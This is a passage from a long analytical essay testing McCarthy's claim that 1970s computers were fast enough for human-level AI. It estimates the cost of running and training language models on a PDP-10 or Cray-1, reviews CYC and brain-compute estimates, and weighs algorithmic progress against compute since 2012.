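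A small neural network might have done better, if anyone could have produced one. Monroe and Chalmers's smallest network needs 214 million operations to choose a move, and it outplays AlphaZero's network without search. At three instructions per operation, a 1-MIPS computer would take about eleven minutes a move. It would also need about five times the main memory of a typical 1974 research machine, even if each of the network's 6 million parameters took only one byte.

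The 2020 experiment had other limits. Its author simulated the old computers rather than using them, and gave the program the same amount of memory throughout, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines. The dates could be off by two years. He also found that slow hardware weakened Leela's neural network more than it weakened Stockfish.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, while good desktop processors had become only eight times faster. The paper attributed 50 to 70 percent of the improvement in play to better software. However, the tests used only fast games and covered only eight years.

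All this is good evidence that software mattered, but developing that software took a great deal of computing. Since 2013 volunteers have lent the Stockfish project their computers to test proposed changes, often with tens of thousands of games for a single change. Many were small adjustments whose value nobody could have judged by reasoning alone. The 2021 version also scored positions with a neural network trained on positions that earlier versions had evaluated. Stockfish 8 could have run on a 486 in 1994, but developing it took millions of test games, far more than a 486 could have played.

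## Could the computers of the 1970s have run or learned a human-level program?

McCarthy said only that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough to run a human-level program. Producing one is a separate problem, as it is for Stockfish, and the numbers are far less favorable for learning such a program on those computers.

Nobody has written the kind of program McCarthy had in mind, so any test has to use existing programs. Language models are the obvious choice because they have come closer than any other kind of program to doing what he wanted.

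### A billion parameters on a PDP-10

The typical AI laboratory machine that McCarthy described in 1974 had about 1.2 megabytes of main memory, or 9,437,184 bits. It took a microsecond to read or write a 36-bit word, so it could do at most about a million operations a second.

Suppose someone had given his laboratory a language model with one billion parameters, which is very small by the standards of 2026. Developers often round each parameter to 4 bits to save space, so this model takes up 4 billion bits:

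4,000,000,000 ÷ 9,437,184 ≈ 424

A model with 1 billion parameters is more than 420 times too big for the computer's memory. To produce one *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word, the computer has to use every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Those 2 billion operations would take 2,000 seconds at a million operations per second. A 100-word reply is about 130 tokens and would take three days, not counting the time to read the question.

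The shortage of memory matters less than it seems, because the parameters don't all have to be in main memory at once. A large disk drive of the early 1970s held 100 megabytes and read about 800,000 bytes a second. Five of them could have held the model, and the computer could have read all five in about ten minutes, a third of the time it would have needed for the arithmetic.

McCarthy's phrase "the computers of 30 years ago" could also include the fastest ones. The first Cray-1 supercomputer, delivered to Los Alamos in 1976, had 8.4 megabytes of memory and a peak speed of 160 million FLOPs a second.

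| | Laboratory machine, 1974 | Cray-1, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's size compared with main memory | 424 times | 60 times |
| Time for one token | 33 minutes | 12.5 seconds |
| Time for 100 words | 3 days | 28 minutes |

A paragraph every half hour would have been usable for some purposes, and astonishing in 1976. But a Cray-1 cost several million dollars, and the figures hold only if it always ran at peak speed and never had to wait for data from its disks.

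### Small models on old computers

Hobbyists have run small language models on computers from the 1990s. Yeo (2025) adapted a short program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to run under DOS, the operating system of early PCs. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes getting a model to run on a Pentium II. SupraLabs reports that a user tried its 50-million-parameter chat model on an old Athlon PC and found the model "somewhat silly and inconsistent."

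| Computer | Parameters | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz | 260,000 | 2.08 |
| Pentium laptop from 1996, 200 MHz | 15 million | 0.43 |
| Pentium II | 15 million | 1.03 |
| Athlon, 1 GHz | 50 million | 1.3 |

EXO Labs estimated that a model with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens a second on the Pentium II, or one token every two minutes or so. It extrapolated this from part of the model and the speed of the disk.

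The 486 result suggests that the PDP-10 figures above are too optimistic. The 486 ran a 260,000-parameter model at 2.08 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is about 1.1 million useful operations a second, from a chip that executed tens of millions of instructions a second. The other instructions went to fetching numbers, keeping track of loops and similar overhead. Unless somebody programmed a PDP-10 with great care, such overhead could have turned its 33 minutes per token into many hours.

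Even so, the smallest of these models can do things that no program of the 1970s could. The 260,000- and 15-million-parameter models learned from the stories created for *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023), which tested how small a network can be and still write coherent English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on the stories, could write fluent ones several paragraphs long with almost perfect grammar.

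Eldan and Li gave their models unfinished sentences to complete. In one, Alice gets home so tired that she goes somewhere, and the model has to fill in where. A model with 2.5 million parameters wrote that she went to bed, whereas GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, wrote that she went outside. In another, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother refuses her a dog, so she asks for something else. In the 2.5-million-parameter model's completion, she asked for a dog again. In that of a model with 33 million, she asked her father for a cat.

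At 4 bits each, 2.5 million parameters take up 1.25 megabytes, slightly more than the memory of the 1974 machine. The machine would have needed at least five seconds per token, so it could have told a simple story at about the pace of someone writing by hand, or somewhat slower. This is some of the best evidence for McCarthy because it shows that the computers of his day could do things nobody knew how to make them do, though telling a simple story is still far from human-level ability.

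The best small models of 2026 are much more capable, but they are much too big for the computers of the 1970s. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, the leading open model with fewer than 4 billion parameters in September 2026 was MiniCPM5-2B, which has 2.6 billion. It had an Elo rating of 831 on a test of realistic office work, compared with a human baseline of 1,000. If the scale works as it does in chess, the model would do better than the human about 27 percent of the time. It scored 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, and zero on a test of research-level physics.

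MiniCPM5-2B writes about 19,000 tokens for each task in the company's tests, much of it reasoning:

2 × 2.6 billion × 19,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ operations

A PDP-10 would take about three years to do one such task, and a Cray-1 about a week. A program that needs three years for an office task doesn't achieve goals in the world as well as people do, though McCarthy might have accepted one that thought ten times more slowly than a person.

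Developers keep fitting the same skills into fewer parameters. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. By one published estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. At that rate, a model with the same ability as the billion-parameter one would fit in a PDP-10's main memory in about two and a half years. The trend is unlikely to go that far, and there is good evidence that one kind of ability isn't following it at all.

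### How much can a parameter know?

Bojie Li argues that reasoning can be compressed but facts can't. A program can calculate the product of two numbers, but it has to store the year a university opened. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, however well the program is written.

To test this, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked open models of known size 1,400 factual questions, ranging from easy to very obscure. A model's score predicted its number of parameters, usually to within a factor of two. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. An improvement matching the trend in reasoning would have been obvious.

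Other researchers have directly measured how much a network can store by training networks on invented facts or random data. Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a network can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even if each parameter is stored in only 8 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits of knowledge per one-byte parameter, the 1974 machine's main memory could have held a network that stored 260,000 founding years and nothing else.

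Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the idea that transformers store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They trained tiny transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 repetitions and a careful search for the best training settings. The width a network needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They conclude that language models may have room for far more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest. However, parameters can't hold more bits than the memory that stores them, and the logarithmic formula leaves out the table in which the network keeps a list of numbers for every person, place or relation it knows about. That table grew with the number of facts.

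In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated, from experiments on memory for words, pictures and text, that an adult retains about a billion bits. By coincidence, Turing had allowed the same amount for his imitation game. Storing a billion bits would take 500 million parameters at 2 bits each, but the bits alone fill only 125 megabytes, which two disk drives of the early 1970s could have held. So if Landauer was about right, the amount an ordinary adult knows rules out only programs that keep all their knowledge in main memory, not the adequacy claim itself.

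### What learning would have cost

Training takes far more arithmetic than running. For each token of the training text, a network does two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Backpropagation then needs about four more to work out how every parameter should change. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model that Alibaba built to run on phones and smart glasses. It has 300 million parameters and learned from 4.1 trillion tokens of text.

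| Model | Training compute | Time on a Cray-1 at peak speed | Time at a million operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNN-Pocket-0.3B | 7 × 10²¹ | 1.5 million years | 230 million years |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 62 million years | 10 billion years |

Alibaba trained the smaller model on 32 graphics cards in about ten weeks. A Cray-1 would have been far too slow to train the model, but it could have run the finished version at a roughly tolerable speed of about four seconds per token.

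Better training methods would reduce these times, but not by nearly enough. Even if a new method needed only a thousandth of the arithmetic, a Cray-1 would take 62,000 years to train GPT-3. To finish in ten years, it would need a method that used one six-millionth of the arithmetic OpenAI's did, and GPT-3 was well short of human level.

We can also calculate how large a network a Cray-1 could have trained. In ten years at full speed it could do 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed amount of computation is best spent training a network on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, ten years of Cray time would train a network with about 20 million parameters, roughly the size of Eldan and Li's better story-writing models.

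In 1974 Moravec, McCarthy's most determined opponent, had a more ambitious machine in mind. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and reach a trillion operations a second. Such a machine could have run a billion-parameter language model at 500 tokens a second, but training GPT-3 on it would have taken 10,000 years.

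There was also very little digital text to learn from. One of the best-known collections, the Brown Corpus of American English, contained a million words, and GPT-3 was trained on more than 200,000 times as many. A sufficiently determined government could have overcome this shortage, though not the 62 million years of arithmetic, with an absurdly large typing project. At 60 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, 31,000 typists could have entered all the text in one year. Stored at four bytes a token, it would have filled 12,000 disk drives.

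The BabyLM contest gives some idea of what a network can learn from less text. Its smallest track allows 10 million words. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports on an entry with only 12 million parameters, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly to make up for its small size. The entry scored 71 percent on choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair and 49 percent on a similar test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50. The official baseline model, ten times larger, scored 51 percent on the second test, so a bigger network alone would probably not have helped. Even one pass through that much text would have taken a Cray-1 more than two months, without counting the repeated layers, and the network would have learned some grammar and almost nothing else.

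Learning works on a 1970s machine at a small enough scale. In *ATTN/11*, a hobbyist, dbrll, wrote a transformer for the PDP-11, a smaller relative of the PDP-10. It has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a string of eight digits. The first version, in Fortran, would have taken about six and a half hours to train. After dbrll gave each layer its own learning rate and replaced the decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, training took five and a half minutes on a real PDP-11/34A. As with exclusive-or on an IBM 704, the hardware was good enough for a toy problem, but researchers lacked the method.

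### A network from 1989, trained again

In 2022, Karpathy tried a cleaner comparison of ideas and hardware by retraining one of the first networks to learn a practical task with backpropagation. LeCun and colleagues had built it in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters, learned from 7,291 small images, and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. Karpathy's laptop trained it in 90 seconds.

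He then added ideas from the 33 years since. He changed the measure of error used in training and adopted a newer procedure for adjusting the weights. He also shifted the images slightly at random to add variety, and randomly switched off some of the network's units during training to keep it from memorizing the images. Separately, he trained the network on more images.

| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
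|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 4.09% wrong | 2.74% wrong |
| Modern methods | 1.59% wrong | 1.25% wrong |

Modern ideas removed about 60 percent of the errors on the same amount of data, without making the finished network slower to run. Training on seven times as much data, with no new ideas, removed a third of the errors. The exact figures are a little uncertain because the original images no longer exist, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection. He also judged each change on the same test digits, which tends to make the final result look better than it is.

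The better methods needed almost four times as much training, which in 1989 would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three. Karpathy also ran out of improvements fairly soon. He concluded that if he had gone back to 1989 with everything he knew, he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

This experiment supports McCarthy's side more than one might expect. The original training run needed about 64 billion operations, which would have taken the 1974 machine 18 hours at full efficiency. A month is more realistic, since the run took three days on the Sun, which was perhaps ten times faster. A 1974 laboratory that knew about backpropagation could therefore have trained a useful digit reader, but not much more.

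### What if people write the program?

McCarthy could have objected that the arithmetic about training didn't apply to his approach. He expected people to write the human-level program in logic, so no computer would have to perform 10²³ operations to learn it. The time it takes to write a program doesn't depend much on the speed of the computer.

The most thorough test of this reply is CYC. Lenat came to it after his doctoral program at Stanford, AM, which searched for interesting mathematical concepts. AM began with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, rediscovered things like prime numbers, and then ran out of interesting ideas. Lenat decided that such programs needed a huge stock of common sense, and in 1984 he set out to have people type it in. (AM had already met the limits of its computer. Lenat and John Seely Brown later wrote that he kept having to redesign its representations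 to save a few hundred cells of memory.)

Lenat (1995) gave examples of what CYC had to know: people must be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. He thought nobody would bother to publish such facts, even in children's books, so somebody had to write them down for the machine. Once CYC had enough of them, it was supposed to start learning on its own by reading.

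In 1986 Lenat estimated that CYC would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and the obituary *Douglas B. Lenat* gives much the same figures. Lenat's higher estimate of the labor was about right, but CYC took far more rules than he expected and was not finished. It used two-thirds of the 3,000 person-years (sixty people working for fifty years) that Turing thought might be enough for a machine to pass as human.

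CYC did find customers. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic all tried it, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how CYC spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organizational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and CYC inferred that they knew each other. That inference used common sense, but the company still had to interview experts and enter their knowledge for each new customer, as the builders of expert systems had always done. CYC never learned by reading on the scale Lenat had promised. In his last years, Lenat argued for connecting CYC to language models to make the models more trustworthy.

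CYC arguably wasn't the program McCarthy wanted. In 2007 he called it a "large but spotty" collection of facts, and he had already predicted its failure by saying that more axioms of the same kind would not be enough. But that failure also makes his own position harder to defend, because he needed a representation so much better than CYC's that people could finish the job by hand, and neither he nor anyone else found one. CYC also shows that a written program can need a lot of memory. Thirty million assertions are 114 for every word in the 1974 machine's main memory, so they would have had to be stored on disk, too.

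### Brains and childhoods

Before AI came close to human level, the human brain was the only human-level system whose computing power anyone could try to estimate. Moravec's final estimate was 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reviewed several ways to estimate it. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, but he was far from certain. Estimates based on how neurons work mostly ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second.

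At 10¹⁵ operations per second, one second of thought would take a Cray-1 about 72 days and a PDP-10 about 32 years. Even at 10¹³, it would take the Cray-1 17 hours.

These figures can't settle whether a 1970s computer could have run a human-level program, because they estimate how much computation would be enough, not the minimum needed. By Carlsmith's middle figure, a person multiplying two four-digit numbers in half a minute would use more than 10¹⁶ operations. A PDP-10 did it with one instruction, in a few millionths of a second. McCarthy thought much of intelligence might turn out to need similarly little computation once people understood it. This was at least partly right for multiplication and chess, but nobody has found a method for recognizing a face or understanding a sentence that needs anywhere near as little.

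The brain is a better guide to learning. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that a child machine of the kind Turing proposed would eventually work. Its starting program might be quite small. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, which eight disk drives of the early 1970s could have stored. Only part of the genome concerns the brain.

But then the child has to grow up. Eighteen years contain about 570 million seconds:

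5.7 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOPs

That is about twice the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and it would take a Cray-1 110 million years. With Carlsmith's low figure of 10¹³, it would still take more than a million years. A child machine might learn far more efficiently than a child, but it would have to be at least 100,000 times as efficient to finish its education on a Cray-1 within ten years.

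### What is left of the adequacy claim?

The computers of the 1970s could not have learned a human-level program by any known method. They fell short by a factor of millions, so no plausible correction to the estimates above would change that conclusion. McCarthy didn't claim that they could have learned one, but people who quote him on old computers often leave out the distinction between running such a program and learning it.

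The claim is also wrong if it means that an ordinary laboratory machine could have run a program like a modern language model at a useful speed. McCarthy can hardly be blamed for not foreseeing language models, but he said the machines were fast enough, and they were too slow for the most capable programs that now exist. A Cray-1 could have run a small language model slowly, but not one that works as well as a person.

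A weaker version of the claim holds. McCarthy was right that for decades people got much less out of their computers than the hardware allowed. Computers of the 1970s could have read handwriting and told simple stories if someone had known how to program them or had supplied the trained networks.

Nobody can test whether an unwritten program could reach human level on a PDP-10 with a few disk drives. The disks could have held an adult's knowledge, and no theorem sets a minimum number of operations for intelligence. Engineers now work hard to make models small because companies want them on phones, yet the best models with 2 or 3 billion parameters still fall well short of people. That counts only somewhat against McCarthy, because nearly all those engineers are shrinking the same kind of program. He would have told them to look for a different kind, though he never said what evidence would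 have persuaded him that there wasn't one.

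## How much of the progress since 2012 came from new ideas?

If the bottleneck claim is right, AI progress depends on new ideas, and extra computing power makes little difference between one discovery and the next. The best period for testing this is the one since 2012, when computing power grew quickly and new methods appeared quickly too. Several groups have tried to measure how much each contributed. Most credit computing power with the larger share, but their measurements are rough, and the answer depends on what counts as an idea.

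### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 photograph contest, contained few new ideas. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes its "striking resemblance" to LeNet, LeCun's digit reader of 1998. Both networks use *convolution*, in which small detectors slide across the picture with the same weights everywhere, so a network that learns to recognize an edge in one place can recognize it anywhere else. Kunihiko Fukushima had published a network of this kind in 1980, and backpropagation was also decades old by 2012.

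One difference between LeNet and AlexNet is how each unit responds to its input. LeNet's units follow an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends. If a unit's input is large, a small change to a weight barely affects its output, and learning nearly stops. AlexNet's units output zero for any negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged, so their output keeps rising as a positive input grows. In a trial with a smaller network, this made training six times faster. Fukushima had used the same response in 1969.

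The other difference was *dropout*, which randomly switches off units during training. Hinton's group introduced it in 2012, the same year as AlexNet, and Karpathy later added it to the 1989 digit reader. Dropout kept AlexNet from memorizing its training pictures but roughly doubled the training time.

The increase in scale was far greater. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet:

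| | LeNet, 1998 | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training pictures | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly seven million times as many as LeCun's network of 1989. Krizhevsky ran them on video-game graphics cards, which do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, as convolution requires. The labels came from ImageNet, a dataset for which Li's team had paid tens of thousands of people over the internet to sort pictures.

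Krizhevsky and colleagues thought they could improve AlexNet's results simply by waiting for faster graphics cards and bigger datasets. But older techniques alone would not have been enough, because without dropout the network memorized too much of its training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the step from LeNet to AlexNet a conceptual change, but says researchers took years to accept it partly because they lacked efficient computing tools.

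### Effective compute

To compare ideas with hardware, researchers convert the ideas into computing power. A method that gets the same result with half the arithmetic is worth as much as twice as many chips. *Effective compute* combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give an example. Between 2012 and 2018, the physical compute in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. They estimated that methods became 25 times as efficient:

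300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

By this estimate, someone using only 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012 to match the largest systems of 2018. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by counting doublings. A factor of 300,000 is about 18 doublings and a factor of 25 is between four and five, so better methods contributed about a fifth of the total.

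The figure of 25 comes from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown compared networks from 2012 onward by how much arithmetic each needed to match their copy of AlexNet, whose top five labels included the right one for 79.1 percent of the test pictures. By 2018 the most efficient network needed one twenty-fifth as much arithmetic as AlexNet, and by 2019 one forty-fourth. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law, under which chips double in power every two years, would have produced an elevenfold gain over the same seven years.

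This measurement leaves out AlexNet itself. It tracks how much less computing a result takes after someone has first achieved it, so it misses whatever made the result possible. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the efficiency gains that first make a result possible are larger. They guess that scaling up DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program to match AlphaGo could easily have required a thousand times more computing than AlphaGo did.

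### Two hundred language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024). They fitted a formula in which predictions improve with more parameters and training text, and in which each parameter and each word counts for more as the years pass. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months).

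Extrapolating this from 2014 to 2023 makes better methods equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in those years, so methods contributed a little over 40 percent of the combined doublings.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor had improved the predictions themselves. Scale got 60 to 95 percent of the credit and methods got 5 to 40 percent, depending on which models they compared. Some of their comparisons show how the balance shifted:

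| Comparison | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

(A recurrent network reads text one word at a time, and an LSTM is a recurrent network with a better memory.)

The share of progress due to methods was smallest in the years when language models became famous, which counts against the bottleneck claim. But methods improved at least as fast after 2018 as before, and perhaps slightly faster. Their share fell because the computing power developers bought grew even faster.

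The estimates are less certain than a figure like "8.4 months" implies. No pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000-fold. The formula also assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, although those with the most computing power often have better ones. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho concedes that Parker Whitfill's criticism on this point is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Other estimates are far higher, such as the one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

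### Ideas that pay off only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more training it needed. Most of the newer components cut the training needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

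They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM carries everything it has read in a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer uses *attention*, which calculates how relevant every earlier word is to the current one and weights the information from each accordingly. Text is partly unpredictable, so some prediction error is unavoidable. Each tenfold increase in compute removed about 19 percent of the transformer's avoidable error, but only about 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

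At the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, moving from LSTMs to early transformers was worth a factor of 352. A better balance between parameters and text was worth another 3.7. (GPT-3 learned from fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's 2022 rule calls for about twenty.) Everything else they counted was worth only 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Two changes account for 88 percent of the gain, counted in doublings. The total is very uncertain, because the experiments with LSTMs stopped at about 10¹⁷ operations and the estimate extrapolates their results to 10²². If the gap between the two rates of improvement is a quarter larger or smaller than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Nobody has put much effort into making very large LSTMs perform well, either.

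When a gain depends on scale, increases in compute can also look like new ideas. Suppose developers settle on one transformer design and train it with more compute every year. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what Ho and colleagues measured as steady improvement in methods may therefore have come from using one good idea with more compute each year.

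These results are a problem for McCarthy, because a laboratory with small computers could have invented the transformer and seen little reason to keep it. Something like this may have happened with a network that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1991. Thirty years later, he and two colleagues showed that it does the same calculation as a simplified form of attention. Schmidhuber wants credit for the idea, but the mathematics is sound. The idea had little influence for a quarter of a century. If researchers need large computers to recognize a good idea, computing power limits how fast they find one.

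The same computers would have achieved much less without the transformer, which is a problem for Moravec's side too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, it takes a little over four years to make up a factor of 352. That factor probably understates the transformer's contribution, because a count of operations doesn't show how easily the work can be divided among thousands of chips. Dividing it is hard with an LSTM, which has to finish one word before it starts the next.

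### Better text and longer reasoning

The newest measurements of what drove progress conflict, partly because they measure different things. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Improvements shared by the whole field were worth a factor of 7.5. The best model at the end of the period used about 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start, and compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

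Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50. Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers got far more out of their compute than others did, so part of the knowledge was private. Ideas greatly reduced the compute needed to repeat what the leaders had done, but the leaders got ahead mostly by spending more on compute.

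Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on every combination. The newer text was worth a factor of 12 and the newer recipes a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection consisted of pages chosen from the whole web by a program trained to find those likely to improve a model. Patel and Han think their experiment understates the importance of the recipes, because many of the changes kept very large training runs from breaking down, a problem that doesn't arise with small models.

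None of these figures fully captures reasoning models, the largest change of recent years. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published by Anson Ho and Arden Berg in August 2025, estimates how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which OpenAI probably made by giving GPT-4o reasoning training. Based on how scores had risen with training compute in OpenAI's non-reasoning models, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the figure was around ten times, although the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 percent to the training compute. Comparisons between Anthropic's models suggested that about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model write more before it answered.

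Epoch AI considered the gain from reasoning plausibly bigger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. That depends on which estimate of the transformer's gain is right. Ho and colleagues put it at about seven, but Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 even with the compute budgets of 2017. The gain from reasoning was large in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and close to nothing in creative writing. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in several thousand models from 2022 to 2026. They estimated the best score a developer could expect from a given amount of initial training. On most of their tests this ceiling hardly moved from one generation of models to the next, but in mathematics it kept rising.

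Once developers had the idea, they scaled it up. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from later stages of training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning.

### Would McCarthy have called these breakthroughs?

McCarthy never defined a conceptual breakthrough. His comparisons with Einstein and genetics suggest he meant an idea that explains something, as the double helix explained heredity. By that standard, there has probably been no breakthrough since 2012. Attention is a good way to move information around a network, but someone who understands it perfectly still doesn't know why a trained model can prove a theorem. If there was no breakthrough, McCarthy was wrong to think AI needed one to get this far.

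A more practical definition would count any new method that let the computers of the time do something they otherwise could not. The transformer and reasoning training both qualify. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) counts at least four changes in the dominant approach to language models in eight years, from training a separate version for each task, to giving one large model a few examples, to training it on instructions and human feedback, to reasoning models that use tools. By this definition, new ideas were necessary, as McCarthy said. But they came every two years or so while spending on chips kept rising, so the field did not look like it was waiting for an Einstein.

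Reinforcement learning on checkable answers shows how hard it is to classify such steps as breakthroughs or refinements. Ronald Williams published the basic mathematics in 1992. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the method began to work on language models largely because the models had become good enough to earn some reward. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts has to write about a million solutions to learn anything from it. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1-Zero could solve about one in six problems on its mathematics exam at the start of its training. Ho writes in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

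Effective compute can't settle whether an idea was indispensable, because the measure assumes that enough computing can replace any idea. A factor of 352 means that an LSTM with 352 times the compute would have done just as well. The missing-ideas claim is that some ideas can't be replaced by any amount of compute. For example, a perceptron can't learn exclusive-or with any amount of training, so the gain from adding a second layer is infinite. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this case, in which an old method stops improving and would not catch up with any multiple of its compute.

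Among the recent ideas, letting a model write down intermediate steps comes closest to that. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. If the list of swaps can be any length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't work out the final order in a single pass, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The transformer can do it if it writes down the order after each swap. If this is one of the ideas that AI was missing, though, it was already familiar to schoolchildren, who are taught to show their work.

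### Separating an idea from its experiments

All these measurements separate ideas from computing power, but researchers found many of the ideas by using a great deal of computing power. DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to learn how to balance parameters against text. OpenAI's earlier rule was wrong partly because its researchers had derived it from models that were too small. EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold saving in image recognition, came largely from an automated search through possible designs. Hernandez and Brown count only the arithmetic in the final training run, so they classify the result of that search as a better idea and leave out the computing power used to find it.

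Some of the progress attributed to computing power can also be credited to new ideas. Companies bought a million times more computing power because they had reason to expect a return, and the transformer was a large part of that reason. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for the transformer may be too low if the transformer also gave developers a productive way to use more compute. They add that new methods and larger models usually arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. The 60 to 95 percent of progress they attribute to scale therefore includes some gains from computing power that nobody would have bought without the new ideas.

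McCarthy's defenders can also draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which accepts that recent methods work best at large scale but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because they expected their computers to keep getting more powerful. If computers had stayed the same, the same researchers might have looked for ideas that suit small machines. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out, because they cover only the ideas that people pursued.

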